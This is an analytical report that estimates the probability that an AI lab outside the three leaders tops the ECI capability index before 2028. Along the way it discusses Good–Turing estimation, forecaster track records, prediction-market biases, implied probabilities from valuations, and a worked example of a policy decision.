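The last link between outsiders' chances is that they all have to beat the same score. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). When releases like these raise the top score, every outsider's chance of first place falls at once.

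A shared method would also help the leaders once they copied it. The venture firm NEA argues in *The AI Neolab Wild West* that developers of open-weight models have replicated every architectural advance of the last three years.

### Programmes that nobody has listed

A list of laboratories always leaves some out. This report's list of twelve omits Mistral, Microsoft and the Chinese developer MiniMax, all of which have ECI scores. It also omits any government project or start-up that has avoided attention. A forecaster therefore has to reserve some probability for "other", and the obvious way to estimate how much is to count the companies left off the list.

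Leonis Capital counts 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, while Radical Ventures counts more than 40 and The Economist counts 29. Leonis Capital's count is higher because it uses a broader definition, which includes makers of humanoid robots, companies that search for drugs and materials, and developers of autonomous weapons. The gap doesn't come from adding many tiny firms, since the average company raised roughly $0.8 billion on both Leonis Capital's figures and The Economist's.

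If a forecaster gives every neolab outside the six a 0.1 per cent chance of leading the ECI, Leonis Capital's count yields 11 per cent for the rest of the field and The Economist's yields 2 per cent. The nine-point difference comes from how each defines "neolab". Most of the extra companies could not get an ECI score at all. A robot maker, for example, has no reason to train a model that answers mathematics questions. It is safer to set a single probability for the whole "other" group, without basing it on the number of companies.

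#### What Good–Turing estimation can say

There is a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample has N observations and n₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next observation is a new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

A naturalist who nets 100 butterflies and catches 12 species only once should put the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at about 12 per cent. This is because a species with probability p appears exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1 − p)^{N−1}. Dividing by N gives p(1 − p)^{N−1}, the chance that N − 1 draws miss that species and the next one finds it. Adding this up over all species gives the chance that the next draw is new.

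On the 26 ECI records, the method gives zero, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set more than one. Good–Turing estimates are unreliable when few or no kinds appear once, so the forecaster still needs a prior here.

The outsiders' own record is more useful. By Epoch AI's scores, 23 models released between GPT-4 and August 2026 were the best yet from any outsider, taking only the top one when two came out on the same day. Nine developers made them. Stability AI, 01.AI and Microsoft each did it once, so the chance that the next such model comes from a new name is 3/23, or 13 per cent. (Stability AI's was a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Counting it as Meta's would lower the figure to 9 per cent.)

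The method assumes independent draws from an unchanging population, which is a poor description of AI companies. Investors fund new laboratories every month, and all three one-time record holders date from 2023 or 2024. A "new name" here also includes laboratories already on the list, such as SSI and Reflection, because neither has held the outsiders' record. So 13 per cent is a rough guide to how often new names publicly displace familiar outsiders, and it does not cover secret work.

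#### How people judge the "other" category

People are bad at estimating this share by intuition. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent under "all other problems". Others saw a version without the starter, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

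People usually judge a category of events to be more likely when its members are named. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 per cent. But Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that naming atypical examples can lower the estimate, apparently because people focus on these weak examples and neglect the rest.

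A forecaster who lists twelve laboratories is likely to give the named ones too much probability in total and "other" too little. These errors partly cancel in the sum, but not reliably. Setting the total first and then dividing it between the named laboratories and "other" is safer.

### Checking one total against the other

The estimate from past records gave outsiders a 12 to 28 per cent chance of holding the top score before 2028. That range already includes neolabs, secret programmes and companies that do not exist yet, because a record by anyone outside the three leaders would have counted. Adding SSI's 1 per cent would count SSI twice.

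A subtler kind of double counting is to treat the combined total as confirmation of the estimate it came from. The starting figure of 1 per cent for each laboratory came from dividing 12 per cent by twelve. Combining the twelve chances gives 11 per cent, close to the original figure, because it reverses that division. A total built laboratory by laboratory can check the original estimate only if it uses other evidence, such as recent scores, chips or release plans.

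If the two totals still disagree, the forecaster should first make sure that they concern the same event, with the same deadline and disclosure rule, and then ask which input would have to change for them to agree. Averaging is sensible only if no reason for the disagreement turns up. In that case, it is preferable to average the logarithms of the odds, which treats small probabilities more evenly. Averaging 10 and 23 per cent this way gives about 15 per cent.

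### The running question, step by step

The starting point is about 12 per cent, the lower end of the estimate based on the past record. The steps below add up a second total, laboratory by laboratory. Apart from the published scores, the inputs are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The visible outsiders (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) publish models regularly, so their past gaps give some idea of their chances. From January 2025 to August 2026, ten models set a new record among outsiders on Epoch AI's list. On release, they trailed the overall record by an average of 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the next gap comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, such a model has about a 3 per cent chance of closing the gap completely, after allowing for the small sample. At that rate of release, about seven more would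 follow by the end of 2027, for a combined chance of 21 per cent.

That result depends heavily on Grok 4 and the other 2025 models. The seven 2026 models were 6.7 points behind on average and varied less. If we use only those seven, the chance per model drops to about 0.5 per cent and the combined chance to 3 per cent.

The position looks even worse in late 2026. Kimi K3, the best outsider on Epoch AI's August list, is about 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may have narrowed the gap.

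Outsiders do better on other leaderboards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put xAI second in March 2026 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. xAI was so close to Anthropic that voters would be expected to prefer xAI's answers about 49 per cent of the time. On the ECI, xAI's best model was then more than six points behind the record. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026), a self-published account, reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 led Arena for less than a day in November 2025, and a lead that short on the ECI would be enough for a Yes.

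Taking all this together, 5 per cent seems reasonable for the six visible outsiders as a group, provided the leaders keep releasing better models.

The leaders might pause, which would help every outsider at once. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A pause would therefore have to last about half a year, and the outsiders would have to ignore it. That would be a large change, since no model after GPT-4 has led the index for much more than three months. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a pause early enough to matter, and a 50 per cent chance that a visible outsider then takes first place, the total for this group rises from 5 per cent to 7.3 per cent (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50%).

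Among the neolabs, SSI has a 2.2 per cent chance of producing a good enough model in the middle case, before accounting for whether Epoch AI can score it. Of the other five, Thinking Machines and Reflection might each have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top five before 2028 and, if they do, a 10 per cent chance of also being first. Ineffable, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop add very little. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to run its research loops mostly on other companies' models. The combined chance for these five labs is 1.1 per cent.

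The two per cent assigned to unlisted programmes is close to a guess. Together with the neolabs' share, it gives newcomers about two-fifths of the outsiders' total chance of a good enough model, much more than the 13 per cent from the Good–Turing estimate. The newcomers' share is deliberately higher because past public scores could not include secret work, but a sceptic could fairly halve the difference.

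**Disclosure.** The visible outsiders' figure comes from published scores, so only the other groups need a discount for disclosure:

| Group | Good enough model | Scored in time | Chance of a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six visible outsiders | 7.3% | Already included | 7.3% |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.2% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Five other neolabs | 1.1% | 80% | 0.9% |
| Unlisted programmes | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
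| All outsiders, if the groups are independent | | | 10% |

Dependence between the groups matters little, because the total must lie between 7.3 per cent, if the smaller groups succeed only when a visible outsider does, and 10.2 per cent, if no two groups ever succeed together. Dependence among the visible outsiders matters more, but treating them as one group in the table avoids this problem.

Changing one input at a time shows which judgements deserve the most argument:

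| Input and its middle value | Low | High | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outsiders, if the leaders keep going (5%) | 1% | 15% | 6% to 19% |
| A long pause by the leaders alone (5%) | 0% | 15% | 8% to 14% |
| Safe Superintelligence (1.1%) | 0.2% | 4.1% | 9% to 13% |
| Five other neolabs (0.9%) | 0.2% | 3% | 9% to 12% |
| Unlisted programmes (1%) | 0.2% | 3% | 9% to 12% |

The estimate depends most on how far companies like xAI and Meta trail the leaders, which anyone can follow on a public list. A forecaster with limited time would do better to check the outsiders' latest scores than to read more about SSI.

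Setting every input low gives about 2 per cent and setting every input high gives 28, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A fair range is 4 to 20 per cent, with a central estimate of 10. That is close to the 12 per cent from past records but well below the 23 per cent from the uniform prior, which does not account for how far behind the outsiders now are. For the total to reach 23 per cent, the visible outsiders would need a chance of nearly 20 per cent without any pause, which would be plausible if they were as close behind as they were in 2025. Because the reason for the disagreement is known, there is no need to average the 10 and 23 per cent figures.

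Neolabs and unlisted programmes contribute only about 3 of the 10 percentage points. If the question accepts evidence of unreleased models, their contribution rises to about 4 points and the total probability to about 11 per cent.

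## Why small probabilities are hard to estimate and to price

Several inputs to the 10 per cent estimate for the running question are probabilities of 1 or 2 per cent. A forecaster who doubts one of them can look at how well people have predicted unlikely events in AI, at prediction markets, or at the price investors pay for a laboratory. All three are of limited help, because rare events provide few results to learn from and prices reflect many things besides probability.

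### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2025 an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

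The tournament also asked about three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
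| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four happened because language models improved much faster than people expected after the tournament ended in October 2022. It is safer to treat them as one surprise, to which the experts gave two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

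The 2.3 per cent figure has become a standard example of forecasters being too slow. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, cites the figure to argue that superforecasters underestimate AI. The page leaves out the experts' higher figure and the rest of the tournament. People will talk about the unlikely event that happens, but a forecaster who correctly gives each of 43 events a 2.3 per cent chance should expect about one of them to happen.

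The superforecasters did better in the rest of the tournament. Over the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, they were about as accurate as the experts. Neither group's individual members beat rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. The Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

Forecasters had been similarly surprised in an earlier contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH to be about 13 per cent by the end of June 2022 and to pass 50 per cent only in 2025. It reached 50 per cent in June 2022. They also underestimated the best score on MMLU by about ten points, but overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model. The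 MATH result came out as the Institute's tournament was starting, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress over the next two years.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, by solving five of the 15 problems. Other models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 12 and 62 per cent could plausibly have solved five.

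In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, as measured by METR, that the best model would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The model had nearly reached both year-end medians with more than seven months of the year left.

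### Misses in the other direction

People also expect too much from new technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so it is not safe to conclude from the Olympiad that experts should be trusted.

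Forecasts about AI have also missed their dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI automating coding in 2027, but by the end of 2025 its authors had moved their estimate to about 2030 or later.

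Forecast dates for general AI have mostly moved closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's date went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that, as If Anyone Builds It recounts. The median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The date of 2047 came from a survey in 2023, so it was 24 years away. In 2026 the Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which was again 24 years away. (The two surveys defined the goal differently, so this may be a coincidence.)

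People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe, predicted scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were too high on a software test (88 per cent against an actual 80.9) and too low on a hacking test (62 against 82). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

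This is a much better record than the one for 2022, but it mostly concerns the middle of the distribution. A forecaster can get the median right every year and still assign a 1 per cent probability to events that happen 5 per cent of the time. The record therefore gives some reason to widen the range of forecasts for AI progress in general, but much less reason to raise the estimate for a particular laboratory such as SSI, because an outsider does not move into first place when every laboratory's models improve faster than forecast.

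### What a score can show about 1 per cent

Suppose that the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. The expected Brier loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

If the true chance is 3 per cent, even a forecast of 3 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.0291. Forecasts of 1 and 5 per cent both add only 0.0004 to that loss. But the 1 per cent forecast is too low by a factor of three, and an insurer who based premiums on it would soon go bankrupt.

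The logarithmic score is harsher. The loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, and the expected extra loss from saying q instead of p is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the true chance is 3 per cent, the expected extra loss under the logarithmic score is 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a forecast of 1 per cent and 0.005 nats for a forecast of 5 per cent. The lower forecast therefore loses almost three times as much, although both are wrong by two percentage points. A forecast of zero gets an infinite loss if the event happens, which is one reason organisers of forecasting contests often prefer the Brier score.

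The Olympiad question shows that the logarithmic score can separate forecasts of a surprise more clearly than the Brier score. The superforecasters had given a gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier losses were 0.95 and 0.84, both very poor and only slightly different. Their logarithmic losses were 3.8 and 2.5. The gap of 1.3 is the natural logarithm of 3.7, the factor by which the experts had thought a gold medal more likely.

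Better scoring does not solve the shortage of data. If one forecaster gives each event a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 3 per cent, a Yes favours the second by three to one, while a No favours the first by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02 to one. It therefore takes about 54 Noes to cancel one Yes. A run of 38 Noes, equal to the number of questions that had settled in the whole tournament, would favour 1 per cent over 3 by only about two to one.

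Telling a 1 per cent rate from a 3 per cent rate with reasonable confidence takes about 250 independent questions. At 1 per cent, two or three of them should resolve Yes, and at 3 per cent, seven or eight. Judges who choose the higher rate whenever they see five or more Yes answers will be wrong 11 per cent of the time when the true rate is 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of the time when it is 3 per cent. Nobody has 250 independent questions about secretive AI laboratories. The Economist's list of neolabs had 29 companies, and their fortunes depend on one another, so a year of Yes-or-No questions about all of them would supply far fewer than 29 independent results.

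For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, the result would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he does not, it would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.09.

Success on easier questions doesn't help much with estimating small probabilities either. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about events that the designers thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the superforecasting research, concede in that paper with Yunzi Lu that its benefits may fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody yet knows how rare an event has to be for the benefits to disappear.

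### Why a market price is not a probability

Prediction markets might help in estimating small probabilities, because traders lose money if they are wrong. On Kalshi, the largest licensed market in the United States, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and a No contract pays $1 if it does not. However, a Yes price of 3 cents does not necessarily mean that the event has a 3 per cent chance of happening.

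The Yes price can stay at 3 cents even if every informed trader thinks it is too high. To bet against the event, a trader buys No at 97 cents and earns 3.1 per cent if the event does not happen. If the question settles at the end of 2027, thirteen and a half months away, a savings account paying 4 per cent a year would earn 4.5 per cent over the same period. A trader who was certain that the event could not happen would therefore pay at most 95.7 cents for No. The Yes price could stay at 4.3 cents for an impossible event, because nobody could make worthwhile money by correcting it. Some markets avoid most of this problem by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done.

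Fees also affect the two sides of a trade differently. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of Kalshi first released in July 2025, gives the fee that traders paid until April 2025 for accepting someone else's offer. For a contract at price P in dollars, the fee was 0.07 × P × (1 − P), with the total for the order rounded up to the next cent. At 3 or 97 cents, this was about a fifth of a cent per contract before rounding. That added 7 per cent to the cost of a 3-cent Yes contract and took 7 per cent of the possible profit on a 97-cent No contract. Rounding raised the fee on a single No contract to a whole cent, a third of the possible profit.

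Even without fees or interest, economists disagree about how a price relates to traders' beliefs. Charles Manski showed that if traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price of p is consistent with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At 3 cents, that range runs from 0.09 to 5.9 per cent. Other economists found that the price equals the average belief if traders limit their stakes in a particular way and their beliefs are spread evenly around the average. Real traders probably fall somewhere between these two models.

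Many markets are also small. Half of the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied had attracted less than about $9,000 in total, even after the researchers excluded those below $1,000. In one inflation market, a buyer could spend only $33.60 before the price rose. In a market like that, one enthusiastic person can double the apparent chance of an unlikely event by spending tens of dollars.

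### Long shots on Kalshi

Gamblers have long paid too much for outsiders at the racetrack, a pattern that economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias on Kalshi, using about 314,000 prices from 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of their money on average. Buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

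The error in the probabilities is smaller than those losses might suggest. A contract that costs 5 cents and pays out 3 per cent of the time loses 40 per cent of the buyer's money on average, although its price is only two percentage points too high. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Yes contracts implies that a 3-cent contract pays out about 1.4 per cent of the time. That line falls to zero at 1.7 cents and is negative below that, so it is not reliable for the cheapest contracts.

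The bias was about as strong in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts as in most of the others, though it may have weakened in 2025. People who accepted an existing offer lost 31 per cent on average, while those who made the offers lost 10 per cent. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows that fees alone can create a form of the bias, even if the price before fees equals the true chance, because the same fee is a larger share of the price of a cheap contract.

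These results cover the last ten days before a market closed. Earlier research on the Intrade market found that long shots were also overpriced in contracts further from closing, and attributed this to traders having to wait for their money. A Yes price of a few cents on a question about 2027 may therefore be too high. This may partly offset an error in the other direction, because the chance that a secretive laboratory's breakthrough stays secret lowers the Yes price.

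Kalshi and Polymarket both run markets on which company will have the best AI model on a given date. They have usually settled these markets by the Arena leaderboard, which can rank a different company first than the ECI does. Leading on a specific day is also harder for an outsider than leading at any time. A forecaster would have to correct for both differences before comparing a market price with the running question.

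It is nevertheless hard to beat the market. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, on a public benchmark that shows them the market price. By August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price they were shown, and none had reliably beaten it. However, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June by betting $100,000 on Kalshi where its AI disagreed with the price. A developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

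The second figure is less informative, though more spectacular, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and many traders who tried something similar must have lost their $35. Neither result is specific to long shots, since a trader could beat the market by trading only contracts near 50 cents.

### Valuations as bets on success

No market quotes a price for SSI's chance of success, but investors have put a price on the company. If success would make a company worth S, failure would leave R, and investors pay V, then the chance at which they break even is

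$$V=pS+(1-p)R\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{V-R}{S-R}$$

SSI's last known valuation is $32 billion. If success is worth $1 trillion and failure is worth nothing, the implied chance is 3.2 per cent. If investors could recover $20 billion after a failure, it is 12/980, or 1.2 per cent. Both inputs are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Value if SSI succeeds | Implied chance if failure leaves nothing | Implied chance if failure leaves $20 billion |
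|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| $1 trillion | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| $3 trillion | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Investors in SSI are also betting on a different event from the one in the running question. An investor gets rich if SSI becomes very valuable in 2033, even if it never leads the ECI, and gets little from a one-day lead in 2027.

The calculation does not account for time. If success would take five years and investors want a 20 per cent annual return for the risk, $32 billion must grow to about $80 billion on average. The implied chance of success, assuming investors recover nothing if the company fails, then rises from 3.2 to 8 per cent. Further fundraising raises it again because new shareholders take part of the company. Leonis Capital considers a superintelligence laboratory valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it sells anything. If the laboratory ends up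 worth $100 billion, today's investors make only about 2.5 times their money. Investors who buy in at a $1 billion valuation, when the company needs only another $300 million, make about 87 times their money from the same outcome.

The price is also old. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, which raised the implied chance more than sixfold in seven months during which the company published nothing. No one has disclosed a new price since then, even when Nvidia invested. FutureSearch gives about even odds that the last reported valuation at the end of 2027 will still be exactly $32 billion, because SSI may never announce another. An unchanged valuation would therefore not show that the market's judgement had stayed steady.

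#### Staged funding

Investors rarely pay for a whole research programme at the start. In an invented example, a laboratory needs $1 billion for small experiments and then $10 billion for a large training run, and success would be worth $400 billion to its investors. If they had to commit all $11 billion at once, they would need at least a 2.75 per cent chance of success to break even on average.

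Suppose they can wait for the experiments, and that good results would raise the chance of success to 40 per cent. Spending $10 billion after good results has an expected profit of $150 billion. The experiments are therefore worth paying $1 billion for even if the chance of good results is just 0.67 per cent, which makes the overall chance of success 0.27 per cent. Staging the investment has cut the required chance of success to a tenth of its previous level. Outsiders can therefore infer much less about an investor's optimism from an early investment in a neolab than from a large late one.

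This only works if the first stage produces results that investors can interpret. Biotechnology companies have clinical trials with set endpoints and a regulator who checks them. Leonis Capital points out that neolabs have no equivalent, and that investors reprice them on the founders' careers, new hires, chip contracts, private tests and the enthusiasm of other investors. In late 2025 Thinking Machines tried to raise money at $50 billion, about four times its previous valuation, but did not complete the round, so its valuation stayed at $12 billion. If the company would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, the $50 billion price implied a 5 per cent chance of success and the $12 billion price implied 1.2 per cent, although little public evidence about the research had changed.

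#### Acquisition and the price of talent

A failed laboratory is still worth something if a bigger company wants its people. Leonis Capital cites Inflection, Adept and Character AI, whose teams were still valuable to larger companies after the start-ups could no longer continue alone. But the $20 billion in the example would be a very high floor for SSI. It comes to $400 million for each of the company's roughly 50 staff, before subtracting the value of any cash and equipment the buyer also got. A floor of $5 billion would be $100 million each and would put the implied chance at 2.7 per cent.

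High valuations also help companies hire. Leonis Capital estimates that only a few thousand people could credibly lead the training of a nearly state-of-the-art model, and some have been offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay where they are. A start-up with a high valuation can match these offers with shares. Investors may then accept a high price partly because it helps the company hire the researchers who might justify it. In that case, the price reflects both the cost of trying and a forecast of success.

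Some shareholders also profit in ways that others cannot. Suppose a chip maker invests $5 billion in a laboratory, the laboratory spends $4 billion of it on the chip maker's chips, and the chip maker keeps 70 cents of each dollar of those sales as profit. The chip maker gets $2.8 billion back, so its net stake is $2.2 billion. It could rationally make the investment with less than half the confidence that an ordinary fund would need.

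People who think a private company is overvalued usually cannot bet against it. They can only decline to invest, so the price mostly reflects the views of optimists. In public markets pessimists can sell, which is why Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek-R1 was a better record of changing opinion than a neolab's funding round. SSI's valuation is consistent with the 1 per cent estimate, but also with 0.4 or 8 per cent, so it does little to support that estimate.

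### Yes-or-no forecasts and the size of the outcome

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, has a more basic objection to forecasts like the running question. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish bets that pay a fixed amount on a yes-or-no event from exposures whose gains or losses depend on the event's size. Most real exposures are of the second kind, and they are much more vulnerable to extreme events and model errors. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, complains that researchers far too often substitute one for the other.

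A weakness of the running question is that it ignores the size and duration of a lead. It would settle as Yes if Meta led by one point for an afternoon, which would hardly matter. It would also settle as Yes if a hidden laboratory arrived thirty points ahead and stayed there, and that could change which company or country controls the most powerful technology in the world.

A standard model of extreme losses shows how much a yes-or-no forecast can leave out. Suppose that the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^{−α}, with a smaller α meaning a fatter tail. Among losses that exceed some threshold K, the average is then

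$$E[X\mid X>K]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}K\qquad(\alpha>1)$$

The average damage once K is passed is twice K if α is 2, and eleven times K if α is 1.1. Two forecasters using these values could agree on a 1 per cent chance of passing K and still disagree by a factor of more than five about the expected damage. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. A short history rarely provides enough data to show which value of α is correct.

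Taleb later called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues reply that it was never meant to measure extreme risks, and that decisions about such risks need probabilities anyway. Governments cannot prepare fully for every disaster somebody can describe, so they have to choose based on how likely they think each one is. Without some way to dismiss far-fetched stories, anyone with a frightening one could veto any technology. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

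They also ask what an American president should have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent. He would presumably have bought masks, but whether he believed the briefings might have depended on whether the briefers had a measured track record.

Even forecasters with a good track record raise many false alarms when the event is rare. Tetlock and colleagues use illustrative figures, based on earlier tournaments, in which superforecasters who catch half of all real events also raise an alarm in 16 per cent of cases where nothing happens, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary forecasters. In 1,000 situations where the true chance is 3 per cent, both groups would catch 15 of the 30 real events. The superforecasters would also raise 155 false alarms, so 9 per cent of their alarms would be real. The ordinary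 forecasters would raise about 300, and 5 per cent of theirs would be real. A government that listened to the better forecasters would waste much less effort, but it would still have to act on warnings that are usually wrong.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Taleb is associated with Universa, an investment firm that protects clients against market crashes, and Tetlock's reputation rests on forecasting tournaments. Their positions are easier to combine than their tone suggests. Decisions about extreme events require a probability, as Tetlock and colleagues argue, but Taleb is right that the probability alone cannot settle them.

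### A decision that depends on 1 or 5 per cent

Suppose that a government is considering inspections of secretive AI laboratories, at a cost of $300 million. If a hidden laboratory took the lead without oversight, the government expects $20 billion of damage on average, and it thinks inspections would halve that. All these numbers are invented. The programme is worth its cost if

$$p\times\$10\text{ billion}>\$300\text{ million}$$

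which means a chance above 3 per cent. An adviser who says 1 per cent is recommending against inspections, and one who says 5 per cent is recommending them. The low and high cases for SSI alone, 0.2 and 4.1 per cent, fall on either side of the line.

The size of the damage matters just as much:

| Expected damage without inspections | Break-even chance | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
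| $4 billion | 15% | −$280 million | −$200 million |
| $20 billion | 3% | −$200 million | +$200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.6% | +$200 million | +$2.2 billion |

In the top and bottom rows, the advisers don't need to settle whether the probability is 1 or 5 per cent, because both lead to the same action. The government should therefore work out the break-even probability before it pays anyone to refine the estimate. If the damage could be very large, as Taleb would expect, even 1 per cent is high enough to act on.

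In the middle row, the government has to deal with the advisers' disagreement. If it thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, it should use the simple average of their estimates, 3 per cent, which is exactly the break-even point. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 2.3 per cent, which means not inspecting. The decision is too close to call because it depends on which averaging method the government uses.

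The government could also try to find out which adviser is right. If the true chance is 5 per cent, it would inspect and gain $200 million, and if it is 1 per cent, it would save its money. Since each adviser is equally likely to be right, knowing the answer is worth up to $100 million. There are not 250 past cases from which to learn it. However, requiring laboratories to report their largest training runs in confidence would probably cost far less than $100 million, and it would show whether a silent company had tried to build a model that could lead.
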